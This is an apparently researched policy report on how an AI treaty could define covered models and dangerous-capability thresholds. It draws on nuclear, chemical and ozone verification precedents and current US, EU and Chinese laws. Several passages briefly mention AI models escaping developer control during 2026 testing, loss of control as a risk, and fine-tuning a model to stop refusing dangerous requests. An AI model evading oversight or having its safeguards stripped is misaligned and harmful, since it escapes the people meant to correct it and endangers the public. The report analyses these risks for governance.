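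The best evidence on whether the Soviet Union was complying came from the whole set of tests. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. If a country repeatedly tests at exactly 150 kilotons, half the estimates should come out above the limit. The study found the Soviet pattern consistent with compliance.

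The sceptics were right that one reading proved little, especially as the treaty forgave one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. But van der Vink and Paine reply that a country that cheated could not count on the error being in its favour. A 300-kiloton test had a 1 in 40 chance of looking legal and the same chance of looking like 600 kilotons. Van der Vink directed the congressional study, so their paper is not independent of it, and the paper argues openly for a complete test ban. Still, the administration produced no technical evidence against the study when Congress asked for it.

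Combining three independent seismic methods, each accurate to a factor of two, could reduce the uncertainty in a yield estimate to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment expected a factor of about 1.3 if each side also calibrated the other's test site with explosions of known yield. The Reagan administration preferred to measure on site, with a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The blast crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield.

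In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried both the cable and seismic methods at each other's test sites. In Nevada, the cable measurements put an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent breach of the limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. For the test in Kazakhstan, Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification* gives a seismic estimate of 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurement.

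A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and to record such tests from seismic stations inside the other's territory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with the treaty's ratification that December. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test in October, so the Americans never used the new rules on a Soviet explosion. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that a lack of accurate methods was never the main obstacle. Officials who wanted to keep testing had used uncertainty as a respectable reason to delay further limits.

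### A list of chemicals and a test of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore use chlorine legally, but chlorine in a barrel bomb is a chemical weapon even though it is on none of the treaty's lists.

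Governments use the lists, called schedules, to determine what to declare, and inspectors use them to determine where to look. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 holds substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and VX. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies have used as weapons and factories produce in bulk. Many entries describe a whole family of molecules by a general formula, so a chemist can't avoid the list by changing one small part of sarin.

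A chemist can still make an agent outside the listed families, as Soviet scientists did with the Novichok nerve agents. When an attacker used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, it already counted as a chemical weapon under the purpose test, but the schedules did not list it. Member states agreed to add Novichoks in November 2019, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019), more than two years after the attack. These were the first additions since the treaty came into force, Chemistry World reported. UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents CWC Annex Chemicals* (2022) questions whether the amendment solved the problem or only hid it temporarily. Adding chemicals to the schedules also does not determine who carried out an attack or what happens to them.

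AI could make lists harder to keep current. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe how researchers at a small drug company set an AI system to search for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within hours. The system predicted that many were far more toxic than VX. Nobody had made or tested these molecules. A purpose test would cover any of them as soon as somebody made it, whereas a committee would need years to list them all.

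The Biological Weapons Convention relies on a purpose test alone. It opened for signature in 1972 and bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or peaceful justification. It has no schedules and no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then ran a vast secret weapons programme for nearly two decades. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and admit visitors. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets, and the talks collapsed. The treaty still has no verification system. The first American objection had some merit, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small flask in days, so a limit in grams would offer little protection. But without visits, other governments have even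 less evidence of whether a country is complying.

### A number that scientists may change

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that destroy the ozone layer. It gives each gas an ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, once a common refrigerant. A country that makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (value 1.0) and 500 tonnes of CFC-115 (value 0.6) has a calculated production of

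1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.6 = 1,300 tonnes.

A country that has to halve its total may choose which of the two substances to cut. Nobody needs to trace a case of skin cancer to a particular factory. The annex to the protocol describes its values as "estimates based on existing knowledge" that will be revised periodically.

Panels of scientists, technical experts and economists report to the parties at least every four years. The parties can then tighten the limits or change the values for gases already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The change binds every party about six months after formal notice, without new ratification. Adding a gas requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

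The parties used the procedure quickly. The 1987 text would have halved CFC production by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 the developed countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Industry was developing substitutes in the same years, which made each vote much easier because countries would not have to give up refrigeration.

### What carries over to AI

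Computing power is the part of AI most like plutonium, because inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computation they do. Judging by the significant quantity, a FLOP limit could be somewhat arbitrary and still useful, provided everyone knows what it stands for. But 8 kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is today, while better methods get more from the same computation every year. A treaty could follow the Montreal Protocol and multiply each training run's FLOP by an efficiency factor that a panel would revise. The panel would have a harder job than the ozone scientists, because the same improvement may help a lot with programming and hardly at all with biology. A review every four years would also be too slow, because several generations of models would come out in between.

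The accountancy does not work for the finished model. If someone steals 8 kilograms from a store, the stock is 8 kilograms short, but a thief who copies Heron's weights leaves the original in place. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that software and data are easy to copy, share and steal, and they look for chokepoints in AI's supply chain instead. Counting the chips that trained Heron would not show how many copies exist after a theft.

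Capability thresholds look more like the 150-kiloton limit, and they are open to the same arguments about error. But seismologists were estimating a single fixed yield for each explosion, and each improvement in method brought their estimates closer to it. Heron has no such fixed value, because a better harness next year might take the same weights from 47 exercises to 60. Two governments could still copy the 1988 experiments by running both their procedures on one model, which would at least show how much their results differ.

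The chemical treaty's "types and quantities" have no obvious counterpart in AI either. Tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient in a small workshop are suspicious, but a company running a million copies of Heron may simply have many customers. The same copy can serve a hospital and then a criminal, so a purpose test would have to apply to what users do, which the developer of an open-weight model can't see.

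Drawing on the nuclear cases, Emery-Xu and colleagues find a strong precedent for only one multilateral arrangement for powerful technologies with military uses, which is to stop the technology's spread and agree norms for its use. They think AI governance may have to build on this arrangement, though it may work less well than it did for nuclear weapons. They doubt that the IAEA's methods would transfer to Washington and Beijing, because intrusive inspection has applied largely to regional powers. The 1990 protocol is a partial exception, since two superpowers let each other's technicians work beside live bombs, but it covered a few announced explosions at known sites. An inspector of cyber capabilities would see much more. The paper argues that a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival knows what it is, unlike stored explosives, which remain just as useful after a rival has counted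 them.

Their strongest doubt is whether states would have a motive to accept limits, because they find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The test ban fits this claim because both sides had reason to think they already had the high-yield data they needed, and more accurate missiles were making very large warheads less important. As an alternative, they revive an idea from the 1940s, an international monopoly in which a single body controls the most advanced systems. That would need less intrusive monitoring but would require states to give up some sovereignty. They conclude that it is too soon to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is most feasible. A supporter of verified limits can fairly answer that there are only a handful of cases. But the two governments that would have to accept the limits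 also have the most to lose from them, and neither has yet found a substitute for frontier AI that it would accept.

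## Which models and developers would be covered?

Whichever bargain governments chose, most of its clauses would apply only to models the treaty covered. Coverage could depend on the computation used in training, what the model can do, the size of the company that made it, how many people use it, or some mixture of these. Lawmakers have tried all of these tests since 2023, though in domestic rules written without a treaty in mind.

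### The scope clauses in current law

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". A model belongs to that class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, but a company can contest this with evidence about what its model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. One of the criteria it must consider is the model's reach, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

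American states set the compute threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Illinois's SB 315 will apply the same compute and revenue thresholds from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

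New York adopted them in two steps. The RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, covered only models that met both a threshold of 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million, and it defined a large developer by spending on computation, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment in March 2026 replaced the spending test with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The final definition of a covered model follows California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House, also uses 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This agreement is mostly the result of copying, so it is weak evidence for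 the number. The figure goes back to a 2023 executive order by Joe Biden, which Trump revoked.

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on 2 June, sets no computation threshold. It tells agencies to build classified tests of models' cyber abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and the order rules out any reading that would create a licence requirement. The administration finished the detailed framework in August and kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the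 framework covers as an open question. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers.

China's main rules cover public services rather than models. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images or other content. They set no compute threshold and exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A start-up with a small public chatbot therefore has to comply, while a laboratory that trains a model the size of Heron and never lets the public use it does not, whereas California would cover only the laboratory.

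| Rule | Which models | Which developers | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can add others | Companies that put models on the EU market | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | All, but most duties need revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | As in California | From 1 January 2027 |
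| US executive order | Result on classified cyber tests | Volunteers, reportedly American only | Framework finished but unpublished |
| China, Interim Measures | No model test | Anyone offering a generative AI service to the mainland public | In force since August 2023 |

American rules also differ on whether they cover foreign developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which would include Chinese companies. If Politico is right, the federal scheme leaves them out. The United States would have to settle on its own scope clause before it could offer China a common one.

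### What goes into the count

Companies rarely publish their training computation, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data and N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token. Many large models use only part of themselves at a time, so N is often much smaller than the total. The 6 is made up of about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

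Take a second invented model, Egret, with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 4 × 10^13 tokens of training data:

6 × 4 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Egret's initial training puts it far above the European threshold and 4% short of the American one. Its makers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the good attempts. This adds another 10% to the training compute, bringing the total to 1.06 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so Egret is a frontier model in California. A treaty that counted only "the initial training run" would exempt it, even though its weights and abilities would be the same.

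The phrase "including reinforcement learning" would still leave unclear which computation counts. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning generates the model's attempts, and only some of it adjusts the parameters afterwards. If the adjustments were a quarter of the extra 10% and the company reported only that part of it, Egret's total would be 9.84 × 10^25, which is back under the threshold. The state laws most naturally read as counting the attempts too, but a rival government would want that in writing.

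The formula is an approximation, and two honest engineers' estimates could easily differ by more than Egret's 4%. Negotiators could require companies to report every run above, say, 5 × 10^25, so that inspectors would at least know about a model just under the line.

### How a fixed line loses its meaning

The gains in training efficiency that would weaken MIRI's halt weaken any other fixed limit too. If efficiency improves by a factor g annually, the time until a developer can reach the same ability with ten times less computation is

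t = ln 10 / ln g

which gives about 2.1 years at 3x a year and 1.3 years at 6x. Heron took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At 3x a year, somebody could train its equal twelve months later with 10^26, and the state laws would not apply, because they cover only models trained with *more than* that.

The rate is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. That is a reduction of nearly 3x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x, so a tenfold reduction could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. Some later estimates are around 6x a year. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the historical gain came from methods that help mainly at large scale, so small models may have improved far more slowly than the average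 rate. All these figures describe general performance, and the computation needed for one dangerous skill could fall faster or slower.

Meanwhile, the leading companies keep spending more, so more models cross the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's 10^25 threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above 10^26 this year but cited a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold that is never updated therefore covers models that are no longer remarkable and misses efficient ones that are.

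People who agree that the threshold is out of date may disagree about whether to raise or lower it. If the treaty is meant to cover the frontier, meaning the best models of the day, the threshold has to rise as companies train bigger models. Covering all models above some fixed level of danger would instead mean lowering it as training becomes more efficient. The European law requires the Commission to amend its thresholds so that they "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising them, but it gives algorithmic improvements as a reason, which suggests lowering them.

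A fixed level of danger seems the better target for an agreement about catastrophic harm. A model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer because a better model has come out, unless defences have improved too. But holding the level of danger fixed means lowering the computation threshold over time. At 3x a year, it would fall from 10^26 to 10^24 in a little over four years, and inspectors would then be dealing with small companies and perhaps universities. Scher and colleagues accept something like that in their proposed halt, but most governments would not, and this is the main practical argument for adding a test other than computation.

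### Models that slip past the count

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose Heron's makers use it to write 10^13 tokens of worked answers and train a small model, Wren, on them. With 3 × 10^10 parameters, Wren takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the American threshold, and it may keep a good part of Heron's skill in whatever subjects the answers covered. Writing those answers took computation as well. If Heron has 5 × 10^11 active parameters and spends two operations per parameter on each token it writes, the answers took

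2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP,

over five times as much as training Wren. The European law's recitals count the generation of synthetic data as training computation, which would lift Wren just above 10^25. The definition in the American state laws doesn't mention it.

According to A&O Shearman, the first version of New York's act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. If chips as fast as those in the earlier example of donated computing power rented for a hypothetical $2 an hour, training Wren would cost about $2.5 million and having Heron write the answers would cost about $14 million. The clause would have covered Wren only if the cost of writing the answers counted. California's definition, which New York has since adopted, has no such clause. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the EU guidelines keep smaller variants of a large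 model inside the law, but as ordinary general-purpose models, without the extra duties for systemic risk.

A treaty could say that a distilled model inherits the status of its teacher. This rule works when a company distils its own model, but it is much harder to apply when a rival collects Heron's answers through an ordinary customer account, because Heron's makers may never find out. Careless wording would also cover most new models, because they train on some of the chatbot-written text that now fills the web.

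Computation spent while a model runs doesn't count towards any of these thresholds. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and they generally do better on hard problems when they may use more tokens. A developer could therefore train a smaller model, stay under the threshold, and make up some of the difference by letting it use more tokens on each problem. Adding the running computation to the total would not help, because that total depends on how widely a model is used. Egret would have used as much computation in service as in training after processing 1.2 × 10^14 tokens, three times its training data, and a popular recipe assistant might reach that point before a specialised hacking tool did. The relevant amount is how much computation the model may use on a single problem, and only a capability test can take that into account.

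For open-weight models, the drafter has to decide who is responsible after someone modifies them. Suppose Egret's makers publish its weights and a student fine-tunes them over a weekend. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill counts the compute used in the original run together with the compute used in later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a literal reading, the student now has a model above 10^26 and has become a frontier developer. An earlier draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), released the original developer from responsibility for versions that unaffiliated people create, and made those people frontier developers only if they met the definition themselves. The engrossed definition leaves out this language.

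A separate computation threshold for modifications is cleaner. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the EU, anyone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Either rule would exempt a student who fine-tunes a model with little computation.

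The most worrying modification is also one of those that need the least compute. Training Egret to stop refusing dangerous requests, using 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, would take about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or one four-millionth of its original training. No threshold for modifications could cover this without also covering every hobbyist who modifies a model. A treaty would have to place the duty on whoever publishes the weights, apply it before publication, and assume that safeguards will be removed.

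Models that a company uses only internally are easier to cover if the clause refers to training rather than release. The state laws apply once a developer starts to train a model above the threshold, and the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* extends risk assessment to the internal use of frontier models. But the EU's rules mostly apply once a company puts a model on the market, the American federal scheme counts its 30 days back from a release, and China's measures exempt whatever the public can't use. This gap matters more than it did a few years ago. The escapes of 2026 described earlier happened during testing, and a company that uses its best model for months in its own research can run serious risks before any customer sees it.

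Nobody has written a good clause for systems of many agents. An operator could connect five models from five developers, each trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, give them tools, and run a thousand copies that share their findings. The training computation adds up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but no single model exceeds 10^26, and the operator hasn't trained anything. Together, the models may well find security flaws that none of the five could find alone. Adding the five figures together would be a mistake, because combining five mediocre models doesn't necessarily produce the abilities of a good one. A clause could instead cover any "model or system" that reaches a stated ability, in which case the duty would fall on the operator. Operators are much more numerous and scattered than the companies that train frontier models.

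### Is a rough filter good enough?

Despite these gaps, compute thresholds still have defenders. LawAI, a legal research group, calls them "an excellent initial filter" and recommends combining them with other tools, especially capability evaluations. A company can calculate its training compute before it starts, so it knows whether the rules will apply. An official can check the figure without examining the model. A high threshold also exempts almost every business that uses AI. LawAI suggests judging any definition by how well it tracks risk, resists circumvention, stays clear and can adapt. Compute does well on clarity and only moderately on the rest.

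That defence holds as long as the threshold is used only to choose who gets tested. It can then be set low, because the developer of a harmless model above it loses only some time. The defence fails when the threshold also exempts developers from all duties, as it does in the state laws for those below 10^26, because then nobody examines Wren.

Defining scope by capability directly addresses what people are worried about, but it is circular. Somebody must test a model to learn whether the rules cover it, and no rule obliges a developer to test a model that isn't yet covered. The executive order avoids this problem by making participation voluntary, so developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had submitted its Astra model for review, but neither companies nor officials have to disclose who took part.

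Secrecy is an even greater problem for a treaty, as Beijing could hardly accept a definition that only the National Security Agency can read. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes keeping part of the secrecy by placing a public screen, based on computation or capability, in front of the secret tests. American export controls have long worked similarly, with published thresholds such as encryption key length that told companies their obligations, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Two governments could agree on a public screen for AI without showing each other their tests.

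*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of sorting models. The duties would apply to the company, so it could not avoid them by distilling Heron into Wren, keeping Heron for internal use, or using its computation for longer reasoning. But this approach would miss small groups, such as one that downloads a powerful open-weight model and makes it more dangerous.

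A developer test also depends on how one measures size. Revenue is a poor measure for a treaty because a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing on sale has none, and neither does a military laboratory. Under the May draft of the Illinois bill, only an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body could be a developer, and the definition of catastrophic risk excluded lawful federal activity. Those exclusions are ordinary in a state law, but in an international agreement they would exempt the laboratories that the other side fears most. Spending is a better measure of size than revenue. Anthropic's proposed framework for a federal law, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covers the makers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual budget for AI research exceeds $1 billion.

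Counting users makes more sense for products that may hurt many people a little than for a biological attack, which needs only one user. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate this year, would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

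### A layered clause

A treaty could combine the tests so that each covers some of what the others miss. One possible wording is:

"This agreement applies to any AI model or system, whether or not anyone has released it, that

(a) took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, counting all later training, the attempts made in reinforcement learning and the generation of training data;

(b) has reached a capability threshold in the annex, whatever its size; or

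(c) belongs to a public or private body that has trained a model under (a) and spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research."

Egret falls under (a). The student's version does too, so the duties elsewhere in the text would have to rest mainly on the company that published the weights. Wren falls under (c) if Heron's makers are big enough. Military laboratories are not exempt. A small company's copy of Wren, or the system built from five modest models, falls only under (b), and only if somebody tests it.

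The two governments would probably argue hardest over (b). If both must agree to a designation, either can protect its own company's model by refusing, and if one is enough, each can obstruct the other's companies with accusations. They might agree that either side can demand a test and that the designation depends on the result, but they would first need an annex specifying which abilities count.

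## Which dangerous capabilities would trigger obligations?

Negotiators drafting that annex could start from lists that companies and governments have already made. METR, a group that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three most common concerns were that models might help people make biological weapons, help them carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research so well that new abilities arrive faster than anyone can oversee them. Several governments also list the risk that people might lose control of the models.

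### Where the lists agree and where they don't

The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It treats self-improving models as a loss-of-control risk. California's SB 53 covers models that give expert help with the same kinds of weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control. Trump's June 2026 order covers only cyber abilities, though his 2025 AI Action Plan also called for officials to test whether models could help with weapons. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, includes weapons knowledge, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control, but sets no measurable threshold for any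 of them.

Washington and Beijing could probably agree on weapons and cyberattacks as broad categories, and perhaps on loss of control. Persuasion would be harder to agree on. The European code includes it, and Google DeepMind has a capability level for it, marked "exploratory", but OpenAI dropped it in April 2025. Three months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published tests in which most models crossed their warning line for persuasion and none crossed the one for cyberattack. China's rules on public chatbots also forbid content that incites subversion, so an American negotiator would suspect that a clause on "manipulation" was meant for political speech.

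OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five conditions for tracking a risk closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible in its harm. OpenAI found that persuasion did not meet these conditions, apparently in large part because it was not severe enough. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, because the relevant knowledge is classified and a company cannot study the risk properly. Two nuclear powers would have that knowledge, although they might not want to share it with each other.

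Most of these lists omit surveillance and military use because the likely user is a government. A security service can transcribe a million phone calls without a frontier model, so a capability threshold would not stop it. The EU bans some kinds of surveillance directly and exempts military systems from its AI Act. A bargain could include promises about such uses, as the Lima statement on nuclear weapons did, but they would apply to conduct regardless of how a model scored on capability tests.

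### The five parts of a threshold

A category such as "cyberattack" can trigger obligations only once someone specifies how much capability is too much. For misuse, that threshold needs five parts: who is acting, what resources they have, what they could do without the AI, what task they are attempting, and what result they achieve.

OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry specifies an actor, a task, a baseline and a result. The actor is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The task is to create a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and the result is "meaningful" assistance. OpenAI sets no budget or time limit, so it is unclear how long the novice has or what facilities they can use. Magic, a company that builds coding models, was more exact about resources. One of its cyber thresholds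 is that a talented computer science undergraduate using the model, with three months and $1 million to spend on computation, has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic didn't specify the student's chance without the model.

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on the baseline. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, and three models released a year apart raise that to 16%, 25% and 40%. If the threshold is doubling the success rate and the baseline is whatever was available before each release, no model crosses it, because each multiplies the rate by only about 1.6. If the baseline stays fixed at 2021, the second model crosses the threshold and the third quadruples the rate. Amazon compares its models with "other publicly available research or tools", which arguably includes free open-weight models,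 so its baseline could rise as those models improve.

OpenAI's fixed date avoids this, but only for the capability level. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI reserves the right to lower its own requirements if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. In a treaty, such a clause would let one company's breach loosen the rules for everyone.

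OpenAI and California's SB 53 also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. An attack on hospitals that killed 300 people would meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's. California was deciding what a company must report on and plan for, while OpenAI was deciding when to hold back a product. A treaty that combined one party's capability levels with the other's harm figure would be mixing standards set for different purposes.

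### One cyber threshold, drafted twice

To set a threshold for cyberattack, the annex would describe ten test networks, patched and monitored like a careful company's.

Under Draft A, a model crosses the threshold if it takes control of at least five of the ten networks without human help, given only a goal and $10,000 of computation per network.

Under Draft B, a model crosses the threshold if people with a computer science degree, one month and $10,000 take control of such a network at least twice as often with the model as with the best other tools available.

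Heron takes control of three networks on its own. It often finds a way in and then loses track of the task, but a graduate who watches it can put it back on course. In a trial, 24 of 100 graduates succeed with Heron and 8 of 100 without it. Heron crosses B because it triples the success rate, but it does not cross A.

Whether Heron crosses B then depends on what the control group may use. If the organisers allow a free open-weight model and 15 of the 100 succeed, Heron's advantage falls to 1.6 times and Heron crosses neither threshold.

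Draft A targets agents that attack systems on their own, whether a criminal launched them or they escaped from a test, while Draft B targets criminals whom a model makes more capable. SB 53's cyber clause resembles A because it requires that the model act with no meaningful human oversight, so it might not cover a $2 billion attack in which a gang steered the model by hand. Amazon's cyber threshold is closer to B, since it is based on what a moderately skilled person could do with the model. A treaty would ideally include both drafts, joined by "or", though the parties would then have to pay for two kinds of test.

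### The first model to reach Critical

OpenAI's cyber levels have been used more than most such levels. A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. It is rated Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

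Models moved through these levels quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's score on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% with one model in August 2025 to 76% with another in November. OpenAI began planning as though any new model might be High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical.

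The evidence for that finding was test scores and expert judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor and also used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of its own. In tests led by experts, it turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser into an attack that ran commands on the host computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control.

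This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. It is less certain that it meets the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems, because the published examples are one browser, one operating system and one browser component. OpenAI concluded that the evidence "all together" was enough, and its framework allows for such judgement. A company that wanted to sell sooner could have rated Astra High based on the same wording and results. OpenAI chose the cautious reading of vague wording, but a treaty can't count on that, particularly when a government is deciding whether its own best company must stop work.

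The obligations that followed a Critical designation were also open to interpretation. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of the work, strengthened its protections, and judged them sufficient. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation, with its advanced cyber abilities restricted. The decision may have been reasonable, but OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

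Astra also reached the top of OpenAI's scale, which has no cyber level above Critical. The European code requires signatories to keep, for each risk, at least one level that the model has not reached. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had already begun to revise the framework. Negotiators who write two levels into a treaty annex should expect to need a third within a year or two.

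### Why one scheme won't convert into another

The same word can refer to different abilities. The table lists some of the thresholds for biological and similar weapons in the companies' policies as of December 2025.

| Policy | Who acts | Baseline | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novice with a basic technical background | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat |
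| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Someone with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert | Public research and existing tools | Reliably producing and deploying a weapon |
| Microsoft, High | An expert (new threat) or a medium-skilled person (known threat) | None stated | "Meaningful uplift" |
| xAI | Nobody specified | None stated | Answering at least 1 in 20 restricted questions |

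If a model could help a science graduate make a known pathogen, OpenAI would rate it High. Microsoft would also rate it High if the graduate counts as medium-skilled, but Critical if the graduate counts as low-skilled and the model significantly lowers the barriers. Google DeepMind would need to estimate how much extra harm to expect, which depends on how many such graduates want to kill people. Google DeepMind's level is therefore partly a risk threshold, and applying it involves the same guesswork as the Heron calculation.

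xAI's line would tell us nothing about the pathogen at all. It measures how often the model answers, so a highly capable model that nearly always refuses would pass. No conversion table could turn a refusal rate into an amount of help.

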